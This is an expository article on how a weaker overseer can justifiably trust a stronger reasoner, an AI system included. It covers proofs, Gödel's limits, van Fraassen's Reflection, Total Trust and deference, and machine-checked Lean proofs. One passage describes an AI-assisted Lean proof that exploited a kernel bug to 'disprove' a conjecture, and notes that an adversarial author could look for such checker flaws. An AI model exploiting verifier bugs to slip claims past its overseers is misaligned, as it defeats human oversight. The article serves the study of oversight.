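# Reflection principles and self-trust as standards for trusting a stronger reasoner

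## The overseer's decision and the logic it rests on

Reflection principles and self-trust conditions are formal standards for deciding when to rely on the conclusions of a reasoner whose work one cannot redo. They come from logic, probability theory and epistemology, and they apply whether the reasoner is a human expert, a machine or one's own later self. In a typical case, a company wants to run a long program on a server that holds a file the company must not lose. A reasoner much stronger than anyone on the staff studies the program and reports that it is 99% sure the program never deletes the file. The overseer, the weaker party who must approve or refuse the run, has the program's text and the report but cannot follow the reasoning that leads from one to the other.

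The overseer must trust different things depending on what the reasoner provides. If it provides a proof whose every small step a simple program can check, the overseer needs no opinion about the reasoner, because a valid proof is valid even if its author is dishonest. The overseer only has to trust the checker, the axioms and the translation of "never deletes the file" into formal language. If the reasoner is a proof-finding system that reports only "proved", and the overseer must license it before it has found anything, approval depends on a claim about everything the system will ever output. If the reasoner gives only the stated probability of 99%, a single run cannot show that number to be wrong, because even a correct 99% means losing the file about one time in a hundred. The overseer has to ask how often this reasoner's 99% claims turn out to be true.

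### Credences, theories and proofs

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, treated as a probability. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, interpret a credence as a price. Having credence 0.99 that the file is safe means being willing to buy or sell, for 99 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. At that credence, the run is worth approving if the harm from losing the file would be less than 99 times the benefit of the run. At 0.9, the limit drops to 9 times.

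A theory is a set of axioms with rules of proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard one for whole numbers, and the set theory ZFC, which is much stronger, suffices for most of mathematics. Two of PA's axioms say that x + 0 = x and that x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(x) means "the number after x". With 1 short for S(0) and 2 for S(S(0)), they yield a complete proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) = S(S(0)).

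The first step uses the second axiom, and the second step uses the first axiom. A checker only has to match patterns. PA can also express claims about programs, because numbers can encode every state of a running program. For example, "The program never deletes the file" becomes the claim that no number encodes a run that ends with the program deleting the file.

Proofs can be encoded as numbers in the same way. The chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency*, from the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, builds a formula that is true of a sentence's code number when some number encodes a proof of that sentence. Logicians abbreviate this formula as □φ, which means "φ is provable in this theory". For PA, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true, as the line above shows. □φ means only that a proof exists. Inferring φ from it is a further step, which is safe only if the theory is good.

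### Consistent is less than sound

"Good" could mean consistent or sound here. A consistent theory proves no contradiction, written ¬□(0 = 1) in box notation, while a sound theory proves only truths. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove something false.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, concerns the weaker property, consistency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states it, a consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out a consequence for weaker theories. If ZFC cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, then no weaker theory can either, since ZFC proves whatever the weaker theory does. An overseer who accepts only PA therefore cannot prove that a reasoner working in ZFC is free of contradiction.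 This matters more than ZFC's inability to prove its own consistency, because such a proof would not be evidence of consistency anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves everything. A theory stronger than ZFC might prove that ZFC is consistent, but anyone who doubts ZFC has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory.

The file example shows that a theory can be consistent but unsound. Suppose a program lists all PA proofs one after another and deletes the file if it ever reaches a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the program will never delete the file, but PA cannot prove this, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency. Adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA produces a theory that is still consistent, since a contradiction in it would give PA a proof of its own consistency. But the new axiom is false, and a reasoner using this theory would wrongly conclude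 that the program will one day delete the file, without ever contradicting itself.

A consistent theory with basic arithmetic can wrongly prove that a program will eventually do something, but not that it never will. Suppose such a theory proved that a program never deletes a file, and the program then deleted it at step five million. One could write out those five million steps as a proof of the deletion in the same theory, which would make the theory inconsistent. The overseer therefore needs only the theory's consistency to trust a proof that something never happens. To trust a proof that something eventually happens, such as a backup finishing, the overseer needs soundness, because consistency isn't enough.

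### Doubt about facts already settled

Without a proof, the overseer has only the 99%, and it is not obvious what that number measures. The program need not involve any randomness, since its text and inputs determine what happens to the file. Logical uncertainty is doubt about claims like this, whose truth follows from what one already knows but takes too much computation to work out. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates it with a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated contraption that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person may be unsure where the ball will come out because they do not know which machine is in the box, or because they know the machine exactly but cannot work out what it will do. An overseer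 who has the program's text is in the second position.

The distant digits of π are a cleaner example. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for digit number 10<sup>100</sup>. The digit is fixed, but 10% is a sensible credence that it is a 7. Nobody can look it up, because the record calculation reached only 314 trillion digits, about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and took nearly 110 days, according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026). Nor has anybody proved that the ten digits appear equally often in the long run.

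The 10% is based on a track record instead. In *Can π generate itself?*, Razeto and Rossi (2026) counted how often each of the ten million possible seven-digit blocks occurred across all 314 trillion digits, and found that the counts varied as they would for random digits. They also used the digits as coordinates for some 22 trillion points in a square and estimated π from the share that fell inside a quarter circle. The estimate was 3.14159313, about 1.4 standard errors from the true value. These results don't prove anything about digit 10<sup>100</sup>, but they mean that giving 60% to "7" would need a justification that giving 10% would not. Garrabrant and colleagues generalize this by requiring that, when one knows nothing that bears directly on a claim, one's credence should match the rate at which similar claims are true.

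Such credences can change through further thought alone, without any new observation. Yuan notes that before anyone tries to divide a large number N, the credence that it is prime should be about 1/ln N. For a hundred-digit number, that is roughly 1 in 230. Noticing that the number is odd doubles the credence, and noticing that it is divisible by 3 reduces it to zero.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues show why with the 87,653rd digit of π. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem, and every statement implies every theorem, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who obeys the laws must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument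 about the opposite claim pushes the credence to 0. A credence of ten per cent breaks the laws either way. As Yuan explains, credences that satisfy the laws and take the axioms as certain give probability 1 to every theorem, however long its proof, and leave doubt only about sentences the axioms do not decide. *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer paper by the same five authors, traces this complaint to I. J. Good in 1950 and Leonard Savage in 1967.

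Unless the axioms leave open what happens to the file, an overseer with lawful credences would already be certain of the outcome, and the reasoner's report would add nothing. Ordinary probability theory therefore cannot determine how far a stronger reasoner's 99% should move a weaker one, because in that theory no reasoner is worse than another at working out what follows from the axioms.

The usual defence of those laws is that people who break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In mathematics, this standard is too demanding. A bookmaker who has privately computed that the digit is a 4 can sell the "7" ticket for ten cents, and the buyer is certain to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that one would have to know every logical fact to be safe from every such bookmaker. A stronger reasoner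 is this kind of bookmaker because it knows more logical facts.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) report in *Embedded Agency* that an obvious repair, starting with rough credences and correcting them as proofs come in, works badly. They explain that no computable assignment of probabilities fits all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, and that the credences swing wildly when they should settle. Logical inductors, a later construction, only need to be safe against bookmakers with limited computing power.

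### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

If the overseer tries to check the reasoner by predicting what it will say, it faces the obstacle that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met when he tried to write about a mind greater than his own. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, opens with Vinge recalling the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

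Soares and Fallenstein apply this idea to an agent that builds a smarter successor. According to the Vingean principle, the builder cannot simply check what the successor would do in every situation, because it would then already be as smart as the successor. In the abstract of their paper on the subject, reprinted in MIRI's *New report*, Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the builder must reason about the successor in abstract terms, and that the standard model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, fails to capture this. The reason, according to Demski and Garrabrant, is again logical omniscience. For an agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs, knowing that a successor will act rationally is the same as knowing each thing it will do.

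Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could play as well as Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves that well, but they still knew it would try to win. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to the probabilities an observer would have given to Deep Blue's move in that position. The observer's forecasts for the two players are therefore identical. Yet a surprising move from Deep Blue is bad news for its opponent, who has probably overlooked something, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The observer interprets the moves differently because of a belief about how each player chooses, which the move probabilities don't include.

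One reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a patient person could predict every Deep Blue move by working through its calculations on paper. That is possible in principle, which shows that Vinge's Principle applies only when time is limited. With unlimited time, the overseer could trace the program directly and would not need the reasoner. The principle also does not apply to games simple enough for the weaker player to know perfect play.

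So trust has to rest on a general property, such as "for every claim φ, if the reasoner asserts φ, then φ is true", or a weaker version in which its assertions are true 99% of the time. The overseer can believe this without knowing which claims the reasoner will make, but needs grounds for the belief, and the reasoner's strength alone does not provide them. Deep Blue's programmers could predict a win because they knew what it selected moves for. An overseer who knows only that a reasoner is very capable does not yet know that it selects for true answers.

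### Two principles with one name

Both logicians and epistemologists have a "reflection principle" of this general form, and they mean different things by it. In logic it is the family of statements □φ → φ, one for each sentence φ: if this theory proves φ, then φ is true. "Soundness schema" is a less ambiguous name. In epistemology, Reflection is a rule about credences: on learning that an expert's credence in a claim is x, yours should become x. An overseer who follows it moves to 0.99 on hearing the reasoner's report. ("Vingean reflection", MIRI's term for reasoning about smarter agents, is a looser use of the word.)

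The logical principle (the soundness schema) and the probabilistic one (Reflection) both let one accept what a source endorses without first inspecting the particular claim. In both, the source can be oneself. The logical principle is then limited, because by Löb's theorem a theory can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it already proves. The two principles also require different degrees of reliability. A single false theorem refutes the soundness schema, whereas an expert whose 99% claims fail one time in a hundred is exactly as reliable as Reflection assumes.

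## Choosing what trust should mean: copying an expert's credences or letting the expert decide

Under Reflection, the overseer takes over the reasoner's 99% unchanged. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the rule in 1984 for the case in which the expert is one's own later self, and restated it in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995):

P(A | P<sub>t</sub>(A) = x) = x.

P is one's credence now, P<sub>t</sub> is one's credence at a later time t, and P(A | B) is one's credence in A on learning B. People who follow the rule and learn that tomorrow morning they will be 80% confident of rain become 80% confident of it today. The rule extends to experts in general if we replace P<sub>t</sub> with another person's or a machine's credences.

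The case for reflection rests on the example of a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain is 50%, then revises the figure overnight. Suppose the forecaster's own manual implies that every possible batch of overnight data will bring the figure below 20% by 8 a.m. Then the 50% is already a mistake. A bettor could exploit it by selling the forecaster a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains, charging 50 cents in the evening and buying it back for less than 20 cents in the morning. Van Fraassen came to prefer the argument without the bets. He concluded that a present credence must lie within the range of credences one might hold later. The same applies to an estimate of any quantity, meaning the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities.

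The exact rule follows from this looser one, as a bet on rain shows. The bet costs x and pays 1 if it rains, but it is void unless tomorrow's credence in rain is exactly x. Tomorrow the bet will be either void or fairly priced, so every possible later estimate of its value is zero. Today's estimate must then be zero too, which is true only if one's credence in rain, on learning that tomorrow's will be x, is x. People who change their credences only by learning evidence and applying the laws of probability obey Reflection automatically.

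### Forgetting and distorted judgement

In a counterexample from William Talbott, someone is certain of having eaten a croissant this morning but expects to have forgotten it in a year and to think it unlikely that they ate one on this particular day. Reflection would require them to doubt it now. In other counterexamples, a drug causes the future belief. If a drug will make me sure tomorrow that I can fly, that certainty is no reason to think that I can.

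Van Fraassen defended the rule against both objections. He replied that in a year I should have a definite opinion only about how often I used to eat croissants, and a completely vague one about any particular day. That vague opinion is a range of probabilities from 0 to 1, which includes today's certainty, so the two do not conflict. As for the drug, he argued that if it leaves me unable to form considered opinions, what I say under its influence is not my opinion, and the rule does not apply. If I can still form them, I have been warned and can commit myself to correcting for the drug's effect. He compared this to people who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains and, once the chilblains get worse, wait for worse pain before predicting it.

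The reply about croissants is hard to reconcile with treating credences as track records. Someone who remembers eating croissants twice a week has a good credence of about 2/7 that they ate one on a forgotten day, just as 10% is a good credence that a distant digit of π is 7. The reply about drugs works only for a person's own later judgement, which they can promise to correct. An overseer cannot make that promise on a reasoner's behalf. For the overseer, the drug stands for anything that raises the reasoner's confidence regardless of the truth, such as a fee for confident answers.

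Richard Jeffrey proposed limiting Reflection to changes of mind one considers reasonable. Spohn (2023) also accepts that it holds only under restrictions, and adds a backward-looking companion rule. Such restrictions save the principle, but to apply it the overseer must already know that the reasoner has all the relevant information and judges it well, which are the main things the overseer wanted to find out.

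### Experts who doubt that they are the expert

Reflection also fails for an expert with perfect memory and judgement who is unsure of being the expert. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. "The expert" names a role, such as "whichever of these two analysts understands the server better". An expert can be unsure about the subject without being modest. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance can be certain of being the best forecaster available. A reasoner that cannot tell exactly what its own credences are is also modest in the formal sense.

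Write P for the expert's credences, whatever they are, π for the overseer's, and ρ for one complete set of credences that the expert might turn out to have. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. Suppose that anyone with the credences ρ is only 70% confident that ρ is the expert's set: ρ(P = ρ) = 0.7.
2. An overseer who learns that P = ρ must, by Reflection, adopt everything in ρ, including that 70%: π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = 0.7.
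3. By the laws of probability, one's credence in a claim on learning that very claim is 1.

So 0.7 would have to equal 1. The overseer can obey Reflection only by being certain in advance that the expert has no such doubts.

The same problem can arise with a single credence. Dorst, in *Evidence*, describes a panel of two people, one of whom is the expert. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and her colleague is 50% confident that Imani is. Suppose an overseer who knows this learns that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert. The expert must be the colleague, because Imani is 100% confident in herself. The overseer's credence that Imani is the expert should therefore drop to 0, but Reflection would set it at 50%.

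Adam Elga's repair, New Reflection, starts from the fact that the overseer now knows something the expert did not know. Nobody had told the colleague who the expert was when the colleague settled on 50%. The overseer should therefore adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning the same thing:

π(· | P = ρ) = ρ(· | P = ρ).

The dot stands for any claim. In the third step above, both sides now equal 1, and the contradiction disappears.

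Dorst and colleagues object that the new rule permits deference to someone who is reliably wrong. If each member of the panel is instead 80% confident that the other is the expert, then whichever of them is the expert is 80% confident of something false. A 50-50 overseer still satisfies New Reflection, because the overseer and the expert would agree about who the expert is once both knew whose credences were the expert's. On an even-money bet of one dollar about which member is the expert, the overseer expects to break even by choosing alone. The expert, who has not been told, bets on the other member and loses the dollar every time. New Reflection allows this deference because it constrains only what the expert would think once informed, not the current opinions the overseer has to rely on.

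### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues define deference in terms of decisions. The overseer defers to an expert if, for every possible decision, the overseer expects the option that is best according to the expert's credences to do at least as well as any option the overseer could pick without them. The expert supplies only the credences, and the overseer's preferences determine what counts as doing well. The definition therefore does not address an expert that would use the decision for its own ends.

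They proved that this willingness to delegate is equivalent to a condition on estimates, Total Trust:

E<sub>π</sub>(X | E<sub>P</sub>(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t.

E<sub>π</sub> is the overseer's estimate and E<sub>P</sub> is the expert's. If the overseer learns that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the overseer's estimate of X should be at least t. A yes-or-no claim counts as a quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so the estimate of a claim is the credence in it. Applying the condition to −X shows that if the overseer learns that the expert's estimate of X is at most t, the overseer's estimate should be at most t.

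Imani's panel shows why "at least" avoids the problem with exact values. Learning that the expert was exactly 50% confident in Imani counted against her because it ruled out 100%. Learning that the expert is at least 50% confident rules out nothing, so the overseer can stay at 50%, while learning that the expert is at least 90% confident leaves only Imani. Dorst generalizes that if the right credence in a claim tends to be higher when the claim is true, learning that it is high should never count against the claim.

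### A forecaster to trust without copying

A forecaster called Alice gives one of four credences in rain. The overseer's probabilities for her forecasts, and for rain after each one, are:

| Alice's credence in rain | Probability that she gives it | Probability of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Before hearing from Alice, the overseer's credence in rain is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.5. Reflection fails, because a forecast of 0.75 should move the overseer to 0.7. The threshold conditions hold:

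- If Alice says at least 0.75, the probability of rain is (0.1 + 0.28)/0.5 = 0.76.
- If she says at least 0.25, it is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.
- If she says at most 0.75, it is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.
- If she says at most 0.25, it is 0.12/0.5 = 0.24.

Forecasts of 1 and 0 are always right. Thresholds between these values add nothing new, since "at least 0.6" picks out the same forecasts as "at least 0.75".

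Suppose a ticket costs 0.72 and pays 1 if it rains. An overseer who decides alone, with a credence of 0.5, does not buy it and gains 0. If the overseer delegates, Alice buys whenever her credence is 1 or 0.75. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.02, because the profit from her certain forecasts outweighs the loss from her 0.75 forecasts. An overseer who hears the forecast before deciding buys only when Alice is certain, and expects to gain 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028.

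The same reasoning works at any price c. Delegating means buying on the days when Alice's credence is at least c. The expected gain is the probability of such a day times the probability of rain on those days minus c. The "at least" condition keeps that difference from being negative, so delegating is no worse than never buying. Always buying differs from delegating only on days when Alice's credence is below c. The "at most" condition means that buying on those days has no positive expected gain, so delegating is also no worse than always buying. For rain tickets, the threshold conditions hold exactly when delegating is at least as good as deciding alone at every price.

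Alice passes narrowly, with 0.76 against a threshold of 0.75. If she were certain of rain or of no rain half as often, the four probabilities in the middle column would be 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The figure for "at least 0.75" would fall to 0.73, and letting her decide whether to buy a ticket at 0.74 would lose 0.005 on average, even though each of her forecasts would be as reliable as before. The overseer therefore has to estimate both how often a reasoner states each level of confidence and how often forecasts at that level prove right, using questions whose answers become known.

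In the original example, the overseer trusts Alice but still does better by updating on her forecast than by delegating to her. The extra 0.008 comes from knowing that it rains only 70% of the time when she forecasts 75%, which her forecasts leave out. Under Reflection there would be nothing to gain, because updating on Alice's forecast would mean copying it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) takes a similar approach to AI systems, defending a "total evidence" account in which the system's output does not replace the rest of what the user knows. It lists several advantages, including that users stay engaged, so their own expertise decays less, and that human oversight gains an epistemic justification as well as a moral one.

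But the overseer's correction is only as reliable as the information it is based on. If it rained after 75% of Alice's 75% forecasts, refusing those tickets would give up 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, which is more than the correction was supposed to earn. Delegation also remains the relevant standard when the overseer has too many decisions to look at each forecast first.

### Why delegation and accuracy agree

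The argument about tickets extends to any choice between two options, with X as the difference between their payoffs and zero as the threshold. With three or more options, no single threshold identifies the cases in which the expert picks a given one, so Dorst and colleagues need a longer proof. They suppose that some fixed option beats delegating. Among all the options and all the credences the expert might have, they find the pair with the largest expected advantage over delegating. They can then set a positive threshold that is met only when the expert picks that option. In those cases the option's advantage over delegating is zero, so Total Trust fails.

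The proof of the other direction is shorter. Suppose Total Trust fails, so that the overseer's estimate of X stays below t even after the overseer learns that the expert's estimate is at least t. Suppose also that the overseer can choose between X and a fixed sum slightly below t, or let the expert choose. The expert takes X in exactly the cases where the overseer expects it to be worth less than the sum, so the overseer would rather take the sum than delegate.

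Checking credences in single claims is not enough for this equivalence. Dorst had earlier conjectured that it was, provided the check included credences conditional on other claims, and then two of his co-authors found a counterexample by computer. There are three possible outcomes, to which the overseer gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. The expert's probabilities depend on which outcome is the actual one:

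| Actual outcome | Expert's probabilities for the three outcomes | Value the expert expects from the bet |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 | 6.9 |
| Second | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.6 |

The bet pays 29 on the first outcome and loses 3 on the second and 13 on the third. The expert would accept it in every case, but the overseer expects to lose 0.26 on it. All the threshold conditions on claims hold, and only the condition on the bet's value fails. So when a decision has several outcomes with very different stakes, such as a finished run, a delay and a lost file, the overseer has to check estimates of the stakes themselves.

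Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as oneself. A common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. It is one of many "proper" scores, meaning that people minimize their expected penalty by stating their real credences. Total Trust implies this expectation of accuracy because choosing which credences to hold is itself a decision, and the expert would choose its own. An overseer willing to delegate every decision would delegate this one, and so expects the expert's credences to score at least as well as the overseer's.

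The converse holds only if the overseer expects the expert to do at least as well on every proper score, including scores for estimates of quantities. One score is not enough, as the less decisive version of Alice shows. Her expected Brier penalty is about 0.19, against 0.25 for an overseer who stays at 0.5, but delegating to her loses money at a price of 0.74. She would do worse than the overseer on a proper score that gives most of its weight to errors around 0.74. Dorst and colleagues likewise found that an overseer can expect an expert to have a better Brier score on every claim even though the threshold conditions fail.

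*A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a shorter proof that makes the link between accuracy and betting easier to see. The proof uses scores that add up the losses from accepting bad bets and refusing good ones. When the overseer's score is compared with the expert's, the bets on which they agree cancel out. On the rest, Total Trust means the overseer expects the expert's verdicts to do at least as well as the overseer's own. If trust fails for one bet, it also fails for all sufficiently similar bets, and the overseer will expect the expert to be less accurate on a score that weights those bets heavily enough.

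A good average score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when the decision depends on one threshold. If losing the file would do 99 times as much harm as the run would do good, the overseer needs to know how often the file survives when the reasoner's credence is at least 0.99. Doing well on questions where its credence is 0.6 can raise the reasoner's average score without showing how reliable its credences of 0.99 or more are.

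Betting arguments like the one against the forecaster also support Total Trust, but they do not support Reflection when the expert is modest. Dorst and colleagues consider someone who moves from the overseer's credences to the expert's, making one decision before the move and one after it. If each decision offers a fixed list of options that includes not betting, a bookmaker can guarantee that this person loses exactly when Total Trust fails. Some schemes still guarantee a loss even when a modest expert is trustworthy, by varying the price of a bet with the expert's credence. Dorst and colleagues doubt that these schemes reveal irrationality, because a bet at a different price is a different option.

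### What an expert must be like

Total Trust requires the overseer's credences to be a weighted average of the candidates, meaning the sets of credences that the expert might have. It also requires each candidate to be what Dorst and colleagues call "modestly informed". A candidate is modestly informed if it is a weighted average of the credences it would become if updated on being the expert's, and the other candidates to which it gives some probability.

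Suppose that Imani is now 90% confident that she is the expert, and that her colleague gives her 20%. If Imani learned that she was the expert, she would move to 100%. Her 90% lies between that figure and her colleague's 20%, so she passes. If the colleague learned that he or she was the expert, the colleague's credence in Imani would drop to 0. The colleague's 20% lies between 0 and Imani's 90%, so the colleague passes too. An overseer anywhere from 20% to 90% can therefore totally trust this panel's expert, even though neither member is certain of being the expert and Reflection would be contradictory. On the earlier panel, where each member gave the other 80%, Imani fails because her credence in herself was 20% and would have had to lie between 80% and 100%.

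A small change in one analyst's confidence can decide whether anyone can totally trust a panel. Suppose three analysts are each 50% confident of being the expert. The first and third split the rest of their confidence equally between the other two, while the second gives 5/16 to the first and 3/16 to the third. An overseer who gives each analyst a one-in-three chance of being the expert can totally trust the expert. This changes if the second analyst shifts 1/16 from the third to the first. A bet might then pay 5 if the first analyst is the expert, but lose 1 if it is the second and 10 if it is the third. Only the second analyst would accept this bet, expecting a gain of 1/8. If the overseer lets the expert decide, the bet is accepted only when the second analyst is the expert, which is a case where it loses 1, so no overseer can totally trust this panel.

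To check these conditions directly, the overseer would need to know what every candidate thinks about who the expert is. If the candidates are members of a panel, the overseer can ask them. A single reasoner that is unsure of its own credences is harder to check, because the other "candidates" are credences it might have had but does not.

### Trusting an expert on some questions only

Total Trust as stated covers every question, and few experts deserve trust that broad. Most people would let a weather forecaster decide whether they take an umbrella, but not whether they throw out last week's bananas. Local trust applies the threshold conditions only to quantities that depend on the answer to a chosen question. For example, an overseer could trust the reasoner about what the program does to the file without trusting its view of how much the file matters.

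For an expert with no self-doubt, Total Trust on every question is equivalent to Reflection, but local trust is still weaker. Suppose Alice knows her own credences perfectly and has no doubt that she is the expert. A ticket costs 0.72, pays 1 if it rains, and is void unless Alice's credence is exactly 0.75. When it is, Alice buys the ticket and expects to gain 0.03, while the overseer expects her to lose 0.02. The overseer would not delegate this purchase, so global trust fails. Tickets of this kind, one for each possible credence and price, force a global truster to match the expert exactly. Trust about rain alone does not cover them, because their value depends on Alice's forecast as well as on the weather. With an ordinary rain ticket, the overseer gets Alice's excellent certain forecasts together with her overconfident 75% ones, and gains on balance.

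The overseer can lose that protection if someone else chooses which decisions the expert makes. If a seller sees Alice's forecasts and offers the 0.72 ticket only on days when she says 0.75, the ordinary ticket becomes equivalent to the special one. Delegating to Alice then loses money, even if the overseer trusts her about rain.

Trust restricted in this way is still linked to accuracy. Dorst and colleagues proved that trusting an expert about a single quantity is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as one's own on every proper score. They also proved that being willing to let the expert make decisions about a whole question implies local trust, and conjectured the converse.

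All of these theorems assume finitely many possibilities and credences that obey the laws of probability. Those assumptions fit the rain example better than the server run, where an overseer whose credences obeyed those laws would have nothing to learn from the reasoner's 99%. Logical inductors, which can be unsure of facts they have not yet computed, satisfy a related threshold condition towards their own later credences.

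## Checking a proof and approving a prover in advance

An overseer who receives a complete proof can have a program check it line by line, and does not need to trust its author.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

This works even for proofs far too long to read. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It came as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Reading one line per second without sleeping would take 197 days.

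The checks took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same raw proof, and several checking programs written in different programming languages had accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that the raw proof fills about 62 gigabytes. On large machines, one checker took 28 minutes and another took just over three.

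Rubinstein reran the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of only 76,000 lines, which also passed. People took longer to understand the proof than to check it. On 22 November, after Rubinstein had finished his checks, his guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

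### What the checks leave to trust

A checker can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem appears to say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

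Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it will compile, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous because its proof does compile. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 of them does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

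The definitions behind a statement can also be long. In the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem of algebra, the relevant definitions took up about 5,600 lines. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considered the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions were right. Its existence is reasonable evidence against accidental slips in the definitions, because such slips tend to make a theorem false and therefore unprovable.

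The Riemann hypothesis is an easier case because its statement in Mathlib takes only a few lines: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts had vetted this statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it was the one proved in Alpöge's files. In the server example, the overseer would have to vet the formal version of "never deletes the file". If that version rules out only the delete command, a program that overwrites the file with zeros satisfies it.

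The overseer also has to trust the checking program. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a programming mistake in Lean's kernel, the small component that checks every proof. Another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers posted a fix within an hour of that user's report. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, had accepted the same proof because of an unrelated mistake of its own.

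De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work if users keep them up to date, since getting past both took two separate bugs. But needing two bugs that honest proofs rarely trigger is much less protection against an author who is looking for them. The Lean manual accordingly groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and recommends the strictest checks for them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

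The remaining assumptions are the axioms, and the Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard ones, which are a form of the axiom of choice and two principles about when things count as equal. To trust this theorem, the overseer needs to know only that Lean's logic is consistent, as with a proof that a program never deletes a file. Consistency is enough because number theorists have shown that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that every whole number must satisfy, so if it were false, a finite calculation could show that.

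Knowing that Lean's logic is consistent would not be enough to trust a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, because no finite calculation could refute the conjecture if it were false. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, use this conjecture to ask when a Lean proof should convince someone who thinks in terms of sets. They show that Lean's logic proves exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ZFC plus the existence of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Anyone who believes those axioms can therefore believe a Lean proof of the conjecture.

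### An agent that acts only on proofs

In all of this, the proof existed before anyone had to rely on it. An overseer may instead have to license a system that will find proofs later and act on them without sending them back. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study this with an agent that has two parts. A fallback policy f assigns a safe default action, such as doing nothing, to every observation o. A "suggester", which may be clever but which nobody fully trusts, looks for something better. When it proposes an action a, it must attach a proof, in a fixed theory T, of the target theorem

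U(o, a) ≥ U(o, f(o)),

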